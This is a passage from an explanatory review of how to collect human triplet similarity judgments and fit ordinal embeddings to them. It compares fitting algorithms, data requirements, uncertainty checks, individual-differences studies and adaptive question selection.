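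Repeats are therefore most useful for checking the link function. A researcher can repeat a few dozen questions, from close calls to obvious ones, and compare the observed frequencies with those the map predicts. Repeats can also help test the shape of a space. In simulations by Victor and colleagues, asking each question twice before moving on to new ones was the most efficient way to test for symmetry or an additive tree. Testing for a strict hierarchy took four to eight repeats or more, because that test depends on whether some probabilities are very close to 50%. With only a few items, as in the experiment with seven faces, the researcher runs out of new questions and has to repeat old ones.

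Nobody seems to have compared repeating questions with asking new ones as ways to recover nameable dimensions, but the THINGS data favour asking new ones. When the dataset grew from 1.46 million to 4.70 million judgments, accuracy on new answers barely changed, while the number of dimensions rose from 49 to 66. One of the new dimensions separated desserts from other food. Only triplets containing at least one dessert give direct evidence about that distinction, and they are rare in a random sample, so a researcher needs to cover many different combinations of objects.

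Whatever the target, repeating some questions is worthwhile for estimating the noise ceiling. If a person agrees with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, repeating 200 questions once will usually measure that rate to within about six percentage points. Repeating the questions on another day is better because the person is less likely to remember their first answers.

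## Fitting a space to one person's answers

Once a person has answered a few hundred questions, the researcher has to find points whose distances agree with as many of the answers as possible. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) notes that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is sure to solve it in a reasonable time. Fitting algorithms therefore start with randomly placed points and improve their positions in small steps.

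### From random points to a map

The computer places the items at random and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the map contradicts the answers. It moves each point slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, recalculates the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. The algorithms use losses that change gradually with the distances between points, because a small movement usually leaves the number of contradicted answers unchanged, so that number can't be used to choose a direction.

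Suppose the map is a line, and the random start puts the mug at 0, the glass at 1 and the bowl at 2. The person has judged the mug to be more like the bowl than like the glass, so the map is wrong. Write i for the anchor, j for the option the person chose, k for the one they rejected, and d for distance. An algorithm called soft ordinal embedding gives this answer the penalty

$$\max(0,\; 1 + d_{ij} - d_{ik})$$

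which is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Moving the bowl to the left or the glass to the right lowers it. Moving the mug changes both distances equally, so the mug stays where it is. If each step moves a point by 0.1, the bowl and the glass meet after five steps. After ten, the bowl is at 1, the glass is at 2 and the penalty is zero. In a real dataset the bowl appears in dozens of answers, some of which pull it left and others right, and the computer follows the sum of the pulls.

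The 1 in the formula is a margin. Without it, the computer could bring the loss to zero by putting every item in the same place. The margin doesn't rule out any map that fits all the answers, because enlarging such a map eventually makes every gap bigger than 1.

### What a contradicted answer costs

The other common algorithms differ mainly in the penalty. D is again the squared distance.

| Algorithm | Penalty for one answer |
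|---|---|
| Generalized non-metric scaling | max(0, 1 + Dᵢⱼ − Dᵢₖ) |
| Crowd kernel learning | −ln[(μ + Dᵢₖ) / (2μ + Dᵢⱼ + Dᵢₖ)] |
| Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) | ln(1 + exp(Dᵢⱼ − Dᵢₖ)) |
| Soft ordinal embedding | max(0, 1 + dᵢⱼ − dᵢₖ) |

Generalized non-metric scaling can also penalize large coordinates, which keeps the map compact. The second and third penalties are each the negative logarithm of the probability that a link function assigns to the person's answer, so the map with the lowest total penalty makes the whole set of answers most likely. STE assumes the logistic link, and crowd kernel learning assumes the ratio rule, with a small constant μ that keeps the calculation stable when items lie very close together.

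A variant called t-STE replaces exp(−D) in the logistic link with (1 + D/α)^(−(α + 1)/2), which falls more slowly as D grows. Vankadara and colleagues set α to one less than the number of dimensions, so for a two-dimensional map α is 1 and the formula becomes the ratio rule with μ = 1.

The next table gives the penalties for four positions of the two options, with μ = 0 for the crowd kernel and α = 1 for t-STE. The map matches the person's answer only in the first row.

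| Distance to chosen option | Distance to rejected option | Non-metric scaling | STE | Soft ordinal embedding | Crowd kernel | t-STE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The last row represents a person clicking the wrong picture on an obvious question. Under non-metric scaling or STE, that one mistake adds as large a penalty as dozens of ordinary disagreements, and the algorithm will distort the map to reduce it. Under t-STE, it adds about as much as four. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, describe STE as giving large violations nearly constant penalties. The probability of such an answer levels off near zero as the violation grows, but STE sums the logarithms of these probabilities,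 so the penalty keeps growing.

### Choosing an algorithm

Fitting from a random start can end at a local optimum, a map that no small movement of its points improves even though a better map exists. To reduce this risk, Haghiri and colleagues fit ten times from different random starts and keep the map that contradicts the fewest answers.

To check how serious the problem is, Vankadara and colleagues generated error-free answers from the true distances between points with known positions, then tested whether each algorithm could satisfy them. Soft ordinal embedding satisfied nearly all the answers on every collection of points. STE and t-STE contradicted a fairly small share, while generalized non-metric scaling and the original crowd kernel algorithm contradicted many. The weak result for non-metric scaling is a little surprising, since its loss was designed to have no local optima.

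The whole evaluation covered ten algorithms, 15 collections and about 500 experiments. Soft ordinal embedding recovered the points best when the answers contained few errors. With moderate or heavy noise, it did about as well as STE, t-STE and a version of the crowd kernel that moves the points directly. Haghiri and colleagues, who worked with people's answers, recommend t-STE. This is compatible with the evaluation's results, because people's answers are noisy enough that soft ordinal embedding loses its advantage. A researcher can easily run both t-STE and soft ordinal embedding, as *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion* does, and compare their errors on held-out answers and the stability of their maps. The crowd kernel is also still in use, for example in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in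 LLMs* (2025), which uses it to fit maps to language models' judgments.

### How the error falls as answers accumulate

In one set of experiments, Vankadara and colleagues varied the number of random, error-free answers from 0.01 to 8 times the dn log n baseline. They used seven collections of points on a plane and three collections of small images of handwritten characters, mapping the images in 50 dimensions. They measured the error on new answers and the Procrustes error, on a scale where a random map scores 1.

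The errors fell sharply between half the baseline and the full baseline. Below half, no algorithm's map had a lower Procrustes error than a random one on most collections. Above the baseline, the better algorithms recovered the points well, and Vankadara and colleagues judged twice the baseline enough for a good reconstruction.

One of the collections, with 788 points on a plane, helps to explain the failures. Its baseline is about 10,500 answers. A hundredth of that is 105 answers, which involve at most 315 items, and about two thirds of the items appear in no question. At half the baseline, each item appears in about 20 answers, but these can still leave its two coordinates undetermined, because each answer places an item only in relation to two others whose positions are just as uncertain. Many different maps can then satisfy all the answers, and which one the computer finds depends largely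 on the random start.

A simulation by Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues suggests that the baseline also scales correctly with the number of items. They scattered up to 300 items in a three-dimensional cube, reversed 10% of the answers, and always used 3n log₂ n answers, which is 1.44 times the baseline. As the number of items grew, accuracy on new answers stayed about the same. Algorithms that rank the pairs by similarity without assuming a geometry failed with so few answers, because they must order about n²/2 pairs.

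The sharp drop between 0.5 and 1 times the baseline is a best case for human data, which can include wrong answers. When Vankadara and colleagues kept the number of answers at twice the baseline and increased the proportion that were wrong, every algorithm performed worse.

### Why a good fit proves little

With too few answers, most algorithms returned maps that fitted nearly all of those answers but were badly wrong. One of them, which uses the same penalty as STE, fitted its answers well but was among the worst at recovering the points. A small set of answers rarely contradicts itself, so a flexible map can fit it wherever the true points are, just as the coin-flip answers in an earlier proof all fitted some map.

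Adding dimensions has a similar effect. Lohaus and colleagues generated answers about 50 items that lay in three dimensions, and the loss of STE kept falling as they fitted four or more. A researcher who chose the map with the lowest loss would always choose too many dimensions.

Researchers judge a map by how well it predicts answers that weren't used to fit it, because people's answers always contain errors. If a person gives their usual answer 85% of the time, 15% of their answers contradict their own similarity space, so a map that reproduces 99% of the answers has fitted most of the errors too. A good fit would indicate a good map if the answers were plentiful and free of errors, because hardly any other map could satisfy so many answers.

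### Rules of thumb for an experiment

Haghiri and colleagues suggest starting with dn log n or 2dn log n answers, then collecting more if time allows and the error is still falling. Their worked examples use base-2 logarithms, so the suggested starting number is 1.4 to 2.9 times the natural-log baseline. For 32 items in five dimensions, that means 800 to 1,600 answers, or 40 to 80 minutes at three seconds each.

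They also advise choosing the questions at random. Their group spent years trying other schemes, and none predicted new answers better. One scheme was to pick a few landmark items and ask, for every other item, which of two landmarks it is more like. In a simulation with 100 items, landmark questions gave less accurate maps than the same number of random ones, except when there were so few answers that both kinds of map were close to guessing. To choose the number of dimensions, they advise fitting maps with one to ten and keeping the smallest number whose error on held-out answers is acceptable.

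They applied these rules to the 100 distorted landscape photographs. Three students each answered 6,000 random questions in three sessions of about 75 minutes. Going from one dimension to two clearly improved the predictions, but further dimensions added little, even though the distortions varied in three settings. The best maps, from t-STE, had a held-out accuracy of about 85%. Each map was fitted to 5,400 answers, which is nine tenths of one student's total and 5.9 times the baseline for two dimensions.

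Whether 85% is good depends on the noise ceiling. The earlier figure of about 80% agreement between repeated answers is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 80% to 89%, so the maps may already have been as accurate as the students' consistency allowed.

Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues ran the same task online. Of 30 people who answered 2,000 random questions, 23 passed a check that used questions with obvious answers. With 1,500 answers per person for fitting, 1.6 times the baseline, predictions were about five percentage points less accurate for online participants than for those in the laboratory. Accuracy also varied more online, and the gap was over ten points for the least predictable participants. An average loss of five points matters little in a study of group differences, but a researcher who needs a usable map of every participant has to plan for the least predictable ones.

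When the researchers pooled sessions of 2,000 answers each to predict a session they had left out, accuracy rose by about five points between one pooled session and four, then levelled off. For a two-dimensional map, that increase in sessions took the number of answers from 2.2 to 8.7 times the baseline. The pooled sessions came from several people, so some of the later answers may have described slightly different spaces.

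### What single-person studies have collected

Studies that fit a separate map to each person differ greatly in how much data they use.

| Items | Dimensions | Answers per person | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 generated images | 5 | about 400 for fitting | 0.7 |
| 100 distorted photographs, online | 2 | 1,500 for fitting | 1.6 |
| 100 distorted photographs, laboratory | 2 | 5,400 for fitting | 5.9 |
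| 37 animal names | 5 | 5,994 comparisons, five times each | 9, or 45 with repeats |
| 8 tilted surfaces | 1 | 420 or 840 | 25 or 50 |

The last row shows that a high multiple can still leave the order of the stimuli uncertain. Haghiri and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which eight people judged dotted surfaces tilted by 0 to 70 degrees. The experiment used only 56 different questions. The anchor was always the middle of the three tilts, because the designers assumed that perceived tilt rises with real tilt. For two of the eight people, t-STE returned a scale on which the surfaces were out of order. Its held-out error was about the same as that of a method that forces them into order. Questions anchored on the smallest or largest of the three tilts would have tested the order directly, but the experiment included none, and repeating the same 56 questions more times would not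 have made up for that.

The animal names come from Waraich and Victor's ranking procedure, in which a person orders eight words by similarity to a ninth, the anchor. *A Psychophysics Paradigm for the Collection and Analysis of Similarity Judgments* fits maps with one to five dimensions to each person's data and compares each map with two reference models. The lower one chooses at random. The upper one uses the person's observed choice frequencies as its probabilities, so no map can fit the same data better. The procedure also checks for context effects by showing the same anchor and two options alongside different sets of other words. The effects were negligible, which supports fitting one map to all the rankings, at least for animals and when participants are told to use a consistent strategy.

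Ranking is also fast. A person completes 111 rankings in about an hour, which gives 3,108 comparisons, while the 32-image study collected about 1,200 an hour by asking them one at a time. The comparisons within a ranking overlap, so these counts overstate ranking's advantage. Eight words have 40,320 possible orders, so one ranking supplies at most 15.3 bits, while a single comparison supplies at most one. Ranking can therefore supply up to about 1,700 bits an hour, 40% more than the 1,200 possible with single comparisons.

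Studies of visual textures have since used the procedure on a similar scale. In *Task-dependent modulation of similarity judgments*, five people each completed 1,000 rankings, or 28,000 comparisons. *High-dimensional structure of a perceptual space of visual textures* reports that straight-line distances accounted for the judgments of each of six people on nine sets of textures. This much data lets researchers study the shape of one person's space in detail, but collecting it takes about ten hours per participant.

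### Half an hour per person

The first row of the table is the most interesting for anyone who wants to test many people. In *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, Colón and Rogers (2025) asked whether people share one way of organizing familiar things or fall into groups. They generated 32 pictures each of faces, places and objects. The faces, for example, varied in age, gender, race, location and time of day, with two possible values for each. Between 39 and 47 people did each task online.

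Each person made 610 anchored comparisons in about 30 minutes: 300 random ones, 300 drawn from a set of 200 questions, some of them repeated, and 10 attention checks. Without the checks and repeats, there were roughly 500 different questions, and Colón and Rogers fitted a five-dimensional map to 80% of them. In pilot data, five dimensions had predicted answers better than two, three, four or six.

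The baseline for 32 items in five dimensions is 555 answers, so 400 answers are about 0.7 of it. This ratio is within the range where maps went from useless to good in simulations with no wrong answers. If 15% of a person's answers are errors, spread evenly over the questions, 400 answers carry no more information than about 156 error-free ones, or 0.28 of the baseline. The distances on any one person's map are therefore doubtful.

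In all three tasks, a person's own map still predicted their held-out answers better than other people's maps did. If everyone had the same similarity space and the maps differed only through noise, a person's own map should have had no such advantage. The stopping rule probably increased the advantage a little, though. The algorithm stopped when the error on the held-out answers stopped falling, so if the researchers used the same answers for the comparison, those answers had already influenced the map.

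Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, found the same with 58 colours and a three-dimensional map for each person. Each person's own map predicted their held-out answers better than other people's maps did, and better than CIELAB, a standard colour coordinate system designed to match perceived differences. The baseline for 58 colours in three dimensions is 707 judgments, which would take about 35 minutes at the pace of the picture study.

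Both studies also report groups of people. Colón and Rogers calculated the Procrustes error between the maps of each pair of people, grouped people with similar maps, and chose the number of groups with a silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. This gave three groups for faces and two each for places and objects. The score is undefined for a single group, so this method could not have put everyone in one group.

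The stronger evidence for the groups is that, for faces and objects, the maps of people in the same group predicted a person's answers better than the maps of people outside it (p < 0.0001 in both cases). For places the difference was not significant (p = 0.21), so the two place groups may be an artefact of the clustering.

To see what each group attended to, Colón and Rogers fitted a new map to the group's pooled answers and tested how accurately they could predict each attribute of a picture from its position on the map. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

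| Attribute of the face pictures | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gender | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Age | 99% | 53% | 70% |
| Location | 54% | 91% | 35% |
| Time of day | 59% | 82% | 49% |

Evidently, only the second group paid attention to the background. Random noise in the individual maps is unlikely to have produced this difference. The two object groups differed much less, and both organized the pictures almost entirely by type and size. The colour study also had two groups, one with more distinct colour categories in its maps and the other with more continuous maps.

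Half an hour of judgments seems to be enough to show that people differ and to sort them into rough groups, since this requires only that each map contain some information about the person. It is probably not enough to measure how far apart two particular faces are for one person.

### Checking whether there is enough data

In a real experiment nobody knows the true map, so the researcher has to judge from the answers whether to collect more. The simplest check is a learning curve. The researcher sets some answers aside, fits maps to a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the rest, and plots how accurately each map predicts the answers set aside. If the curve is still rising at the end, more answers will help. All answers to a repeated question have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test would include questions used to fit the maps.

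A single split is too noisy for this. With 100 held-out answers and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, about as large as the gain from pooling four sessions in the landscape experiment. Repeating the procedure with many random splits gives a steadier curve. A flat curve can also mean the map has too few dimensions, so it helps to compare the curve's level with the noise ceiling estimated from repeated questions.

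A learning curve measures only prediction accuracy, which can level off while the map is still changing, as happened with the THINGS data. A researcher who wants distances can randomly split the answers in half, fit a map to each half, and calculate the Procrustes error between the two maps. If the maps disagree, the answers don't yet determine the distances.

This check is strict because each map is fitted to only half the answers. In the picture study, a half would contain about 250 answers, or 0.45 of the baseline, so the two maps would probably disagree even if the full set were just sufficient. With more data, the disagreement still overstates the error of the final map. If the errors in the two halves are independent and squared error is inversely proportional to the number of answers, the final map's squared error is about a quarter of the squared difference between the two half-data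 maps. The Procrustes error expected by chance, between two unrelated random maps of 32 items in five dimensions, is about 0.9 rather than 1, because the best rotation always produces some accidental overlap.

Agreement between the halves is weaker evidence than disagreement. Both maps come from the same algorithm, link function and number of dimensions, so they can contain the same error. In the earlier example of the four utensils, error-free answers did not determine the spacing, but two fits could still agree on one because it gives a lower loss.

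Lohaus and colleagues developed a more detailed check, which shows which parts of a map are uncertain. Their bootstrap version draws 40% of the answers at random, fits a map, and repeats this 20 times. After rotating and rescaling the maps to match one another, the researcher calculates the mean m and the standard deviation s of each distance across the 20 maps. The certainty that item i is closer to j than to k is then

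$$\pi = \Phi\left(\frac{m_{ik} - m_{ij}}{s_{ik} + s_{ij}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a standardized difference into a probability. Suppose the average distance is 1.0 from the mug to the bowl and 1.4 from the mug to the glass. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the certainty is 66%, and if both are 0.2, it is 84%. Simply counting the maps in which the bowl is closer worked badly, according to Lohaus and colleagues, because a count ignores how much closer it is.

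A second version starts with a prior, the assumption that the coordinates follow a normal distribution. It then uses STE's link function to draw 500 maps in proportion to their probability given all the answers. The bootstrap gave higher estimates of uncertainty, perhaps because each of its maps is fitted to fewer than half the answers.

Lohaus and colleagues tested both versions on 50 simulated items in three clusters on a plane. The Procrustes error and the average uncertainty both rose as the answers became noisier and fell as error-free answers accumulated. Judging by the uncertainty, there were enough answers at roughly ten times the baseline. Vankadara and colleagues found twice the baseline sufficient, but the two figures measure different things, because a map can be good before its details stop changing. Also, 40% of a tenfold sample is only four times the baseline. For 32 items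 in five dimensions, ten times the baseline is about 5,500 judgments, or 4.6 hours at three seconds each.

The uncertainty can also help choose the number of dimensions. For the 50 items that lay in three dimensions, the bootstrap's average uncertainty was lowest at three, while the loss kept falling as dimensions were added. The answers conflict when there are too few dimensions, and the points are free to move when there are too many, so the maps vary more in both cases. That test used a fifth of all possible questions, about 20 times the baseline, and the minimum may be harder to see with only half an hour of data.

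These estimates track the error, but the tests don't show that answers with a certainty of 84% are right 84% of the time. A researcher can check this by grouping held-out answers by certainty and counting how many the map predicted correctly in each group, allowing for the person's own slips. Lohaus and colleagues also warn that their estimates cannot detect a badly chosen algorithm or link function. If all 20 maps make the same mistake, their standard deviations will be small.

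## Choosing the next question from the answers so far

When a researcher draws questions at random, earlier answers imply some of the later ones. Adaptive selection is meant to avoid these redundant questions. A computer updates the map as answers arrive and uses it to choose the next question.

### Questions that teach nothing

Suppose an eggcup, a mug, a saucepan and a bucket lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line that stands for size, and a researcher wants to add a jug. When the jug is the anchor, the answer shows which side of the midpoint between the two options it lies on. If a person who makes no errors judges the jug to be more like the bucket than like the eggcup, the jug lies beyond 1.5. The researcher then doesn't need to ask whether it is more like the eggcup or the mug, because their midpoint is 0.5. This one answer settles three of the five other questions about the jug.

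Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, designed to need on the order of dn log n questions, skips questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones. Before asking a question, it checks whether each of the two answers would leave at least one possible position for the new item, and it asks only if both would. A single wrong answer is enough to mislead it. If the jug belongs at 1 and the person clicks on the bucket by mistake, the algorithm permanently rules out every position below 1.5. Lohaus and colleagues consider it impractical for this reason, since it relies on finding a map that satisfies every true answer, which is impossible when some of the answers are wrong.

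Other questions are useless because the person can only guess. If the collection contains two identical buckets, asking which of them the jug is more like reveals nothing about the jug. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* that such questions make a common shortcut fail. The shortcut is to ask the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely according to the current map, so an algorithm using it would keep asking about the two buckets.

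### The crowd kernel's rule

Tamuz and colleagues instead assign a probability to each possible position of the item. To keep the calculation manageable, they pretend that the positions of all the other items are known exactly and that the new item sits at one of them. At first every position is equally likely, so the jug has a 25% chance of being at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The entropy of these probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, is 2 bits.

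After each answer, the computer multiplies the probability of each position by the chance that someone would give this answer if the jug were there, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The ratio rule gives those chances. If the jug is at 1, its squared distance is 1 from the eggcup and 4 from the bucket, so a person would pick the bucket one time in five. The chance is zero at 0, four in five at 2, and 100% at 3. If the person picks the bucket, the probabilities of positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0%, 10%, 40% and 50%, and the entropy falls to 1.36 bits.

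The computer then looks ahead. For options b and c, the expected drop in entropy is

$$H(\tau) - p\,H(\tau_b) - (1-p)\,H(\tau_c)$$

Here τ stands for the current probabilities, τ_b and τ_c for the probabilities after the person picks b or c, and p for the predicted chance that the person picks b. With the saucepan and the bucket as options, p is 48%. The entropy would fall to 0.65 bits if the person picked the saucepan and to 0.24 bits if they picked the bucket. The average is 0.43 bits, 0.93 bits below the current entropy.

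| Options for the jug | Predicted chance of the first option | Expected drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Eggcup or mug | 23% | 0.05 |
| Eggcup or saucepan | 10% | 0.13 |
| Eggcup or bucket, asked again | 16% | 0.27 |
| Mug or saucepan | 20% | 0.36 |
| Mug or bucket | 30% | 0.48 |
| Saucepan or bucket | 48% | 0.93 |
| Two identical buckets | 50% | 0 |

The rule selects the saucepan and the bucket for the next question. Because it works with probabilities, it can also recover from most mistaken answers. If the jug is really at 1, that position still has a 10% chance, and later answers can raise it. The position at 0 has no chance left in this simplified example, but the small constant μ in the full algorithm keeps every position's probability above zero.

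The procedure starts with about ten random questions per item and fits a first map. It then chooses one question for each item, collects the answers, refits the map and repeats this for about 25 rounds. Scoring every pair of options took seconds per item in 2011, so the computer scored only a random sample of pairs and picked the best one.

The link function matters more for choosing questions than for fitting. Tamuz and colleagues found that a logistic link fitted the answers well but led to poor choices of question. In their example, the goal is to work out whether someone's hair has length x or x + 1. With the ratio rule, the best two people to compare them with have hair of exactly those lengths. With the logistic link, the best two are a bald person and someone with hair of length 2x + 1.

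Both those options are far from the person in question, and in such cases the logistic link predicts a nearly certain answer, as it did for the toothbrush and the mountain. The rule therefore predicts a decisive answer where people would hesitate.

### How much the rule saved

Tamuz and colleagues tested their rule with online workers and 225 images, 75 each of neckties, floor tiles and flags. They scored the maps with a game of twenty questions. One part of the system secretly picked an image, and another part asked 20 triplet questions about it. The score depended on how high the image then ranked among all 225. Maps fitted to 22 answers per image, ten to random questions and 12 to questions chosen by the rule, did as well as maps fitted to 35 answers per image to random questions. These totals are 1.4 and 2.2 times the dn log n baseline for the three dimensions they used.

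Choosing the questions thus reduced the number needed by 37%. The workers took about 2.4 seconds per comparison, so this would save nearly two hours out of a little over five for the whole collection, provided the chosen questions take no longer to answer than random ones. The 37% was also measured at a number of answers that favours choosing. Tamuz and colleagues expected little benefit with very few answers, when the map is too poor to guide the choice, or with very many, when random questions have already covered everything.

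The saving would be far larger in an ideal case. Suppose the items fall into 64 kinds, arranged in a tree. With random selection, it takes on the order of 64 questions about a trumpet before one includes another brass instrument. A method that works down the tree, asking which branch the trumpet belongs to, needs on the order of six to find its kind. But most random test questions don't depend on such fine distinctions, so adaptive selection has less to improve.

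Other tests have been less encouraging. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, concluded that the crowd kernel's rule, which Belongie had helped to develop, did not outperform random sampling on 100 photographs of food. With one dollar's worth of questions, the rule's maps did get fewer comparisons wrong (40%, against 48% for random questions), but a dollar bought only 100 single comparisons, about a tenth of the baseline for a two-dimensional map. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would compare with a realistic amount of data.

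Lohaus and colleagues simulated triplet judgments for 200 points from satellite measurements. They started with 2,000 random triplets and added 1,000 at a time, each time choosing those whose answers had an estimated certainty closest to 50%. They stopped at 10,000, or 1.9 times the baseline for a five-dimensional map. Compared with random triplets, this method improved predictions noticeably but not by much, and the maps it produced were no better for classifying or clustering the points.

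Their criterion may partly explain this, because it has the weakness that Tamuz and colleagues warned of. A question scores 50% whenever the two estimated distances are equal, even if both are known precisely. But that weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Lohaus and colleagues also tried an approximation of the crowd kernel's rule and could not get competitive results. Like Haghiri and colleagues, they recommend random questions, and they cite in support a 2015 paper on NEXT, a system for running adaptive data collection.

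### Reference items

The idea of letting a computer choose the questions is older than ordinal embedding algorithms. *Interactive Scaling with Individual Subjects* (Young and Cliff, 1972) described a system that selected pairs for a person to judge during the session. The person rated dissimilarity numerically instead of judging triplets.

The system relies on the fact that, in a space with R dimensions, the distances from every item to R + 1 reference items determine the whole map. For 32 items on a plane, three reference items are enough, so a person has to judge 90 pairs instead of 496. If the judgments contain no errors, any three items that don't lie on a line will work.

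With errors, the reference items should be far apart. Suppose two of them are a distance b apart, and the person's judgments put another item at distances r₁ and r₂ from them. Its position along the line through the two reference items, measured from the first, is

$$\frac{r_1^2 - r_2^2 + b^2}{2b}$$

An error in r₁² shifts the item's estimated position by that error divided by 2b, where b is the distance between the reference items, so doubling that distance halves the shift. We don't know at the start which items are far apart, so the computer has to choose the reference items as the judgments come in.

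Girard and Cliff (1976), in *A Monte Carlo Evaluation of Interactive Multidimensional Scaling*, compared a modified version of the interactive method with a fixed selection of a third of all pairs, about as many as the interactive method needed. In their simulations, the interactive method gave better maps when errors were small. With larger errors, it might remain better only if it used more reference items, which would reduce the number of judgments it saves.

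The method also worked with people. *Interactive Multidimensional Scaling of Cognitive Structure Underlying Person Perception* (Kehoe and Reynolds, 1977) used a successor program to map how individuals perceive other people. Each respondent made 40% fewer judgments than a complete set of pairs would have required, and their maps stayed stable over ten weeks. However, the study didn't compare the method with a random selection of 60% of the pairs, which might have worked just as well.

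Good reference items proved harder to choose than the geometry suggests. *Improving the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Interactively Selected MDS Data Designs* (Green and Bentler, 1979) changed the procedure so that the reference items would come closer to surrounding the others. It also put the items in random order, because the program had been collecting judgments that it never analysed.

### Using features of the items

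An adaptive rule has little to go on in the first few rounds, when the map is mostly guesswork. Heim, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information*, give it a better start by using measurements of the items themselves. They describe item i by a list with two parts:

$$y_i = \left[\,w_1 x_{i1}, \ldots, w_d x_{id},\; \hat{x}_{i1}, \ldots, \hat{x}_{im}\,\right]$$

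The x values are known features, such as a food's sweetness, and the weights w show how much each feature matters to people. The computer first fits the weights to the answers, then fits the x̂ values, which are ordinary map coordinates, to whatever the features leave unexplained. An answer about two cakes also helps place a melon, because the weight on sweetness applies to every item. The selection rule picks questions that reduce uncertainty about both the weights and the anchor's own coordinates.

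In a simulation with 250 items, three of the six features were real dimensions of the space and three were noise. Adaptive selection, with or without features, did worse than random selection for the first few rounds. From the fourth round on, adaptive selection with features made clearly fewer errors than any other method.

Heim and colleagues also ran the most thorough test with people's answers. They had three online workers answer each of the 296,310 possible anchored comparisons of 85 shoes and kept the majority answer, so a human answer was available for any question an algorithm chose. Each round added one question per shoe.

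Features helped here too. Predictions from the neural-network features alone were wrong on 39% of the comparisons, and most methods did better than that after two rounds. But the gap between adaptive and random selection was much smaller than in the simulation, and without features the adaptive rule again started badly. Heim and colleagues suspect that noise in the answers narrowed the gap, even though the workers were unanimous on 82% of the questions. Majority voting had also removed some of the errors, so a single person's unfiltered answers would be noisier.

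The features don't have to match people's judgments closely to be useful. In a test on 73 foods, predictions based only on ratings of six tastes were wrong for 46% of comparisons, hardly better than guessing. The ratings still helped the algorithm because it gave sweetness a large weight and often ignored sourness and spiciness.

### Ranking several items at once

A computer can also ask for more in each question. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, have people rank several items by their similarity to an anchor. Their selection method, InfoTuple, scores a question by

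$$I = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_D\left[H(R \mid D)\right]$$

where R is the ranking the person will give and D the true distances. The first term is the uncertainty about the ranking. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the distances were known, because people hesitate. For the jug, the saucepan and the bucket, the first is 1.00 bits and the second 0.07, and the difference is the same 0.93 as in the table. For the two identical buckets both terms are 1, so the score is zero.

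Both formulas give the same number, but this one is easier to calculate for rankings. Four items have 24 possible orders, and the crowd kernel's formula would need a new set of probabilities for each order. InfoTuple only has to average over one batch of plausible distances, which it draws by adding random noise to the distances on the current map. The drawback is that the noise has the same standard deviation for every distance, so a distance estimated from dozens of answers is treated as being as uncertain as one that no answer concerns.

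Canal and colleagues first simulated 500 points on a plane. InfoTuple recovered the order of the distances faster than the crowd kernel's rule or random questions, even in a test where a third of the simulated rankings were reversed. Longer rankings did better even when a ranking of four items was counted as three comparisons. Longer rankings didn't help random questions when counted this way, so the choice of items must have made the difference.

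They then asked more than 7,000 online workers 192,000 questions about 3,000 food images, choosing the questions either with InfoTuple or at random. For the same total worker time, InfoTuple predicted 1,200 held-out comparisons better than random selection, and rankings of four did better than single comparisons. Response times rose modestly as questions grew to six items and an anchor, then much more steeply.

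The workers' rankings of four also agreed better with the fitted map than their single comparisons did. Canal and colleagues suggest that the extra items provide context and make people more consistent. Their quality check could also explain the difference. They repeated one question in each batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the two answers differed. Someone clicking at random passes this check half the time with a single comparison, but only one time in 24 with a ranking of four, so the check probably removed more careless answers from the rankings.

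### Many triplets from one screen

Wilber and colleagues chose the questions at random and changed the display. A worker saw one food next to a grid of n others and clicked on the k that would taste most similar to it. Each chosen food counts as closer to the first food than each rejected one, so a grid gives k(n − k) anchored comparisons, or 48 when the worker chooses four from 16.

These 48 comparisons overlap, as those from a ranking do. There are 1,820 ways to choose four items from 16, so one screen supplies at most 10.8 bits. Some foods also appear in more comparisons than others, because they are more often among the most similar. In a sample of 59,520 comparisons, each food appeared about 1,785 times on average. The standard deviation was 187 with the grid and 36 with random triplets, so the grid locates some foods better than others. For an equal number of comparisons, random triplets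 gave better maps, both in simulations and with people's answers.

But workers produce grid comparisons much faster. The table gives results for several of the displays, each with one dollar's worth of screens.

| Display | Comparisons per screen | Median seconds per screen | Comparisons the map gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 of 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Choose 1 of 8 | 7 | 3.0 | 40% |
| Choose 4 of 8 | 16 | 7.7 | 27% |
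| Choose 4 of 12 | 32 | 8.7 | 24% |
| Choose 4 of 16 | 48 | 9.6 | 23% |

A map from the largest grid cost $0.75, 85% less than the $5.00 that an equally good map from random triplets would have cost. Workers were paid the same for each screen however long it took, so they earned about $10 an hour on the smallest grid and less than $4 on the largest. If a single comparison takes between 2.4 and 3.5 seconds, the largest grid saves only 40% to 60% of the workers' time.

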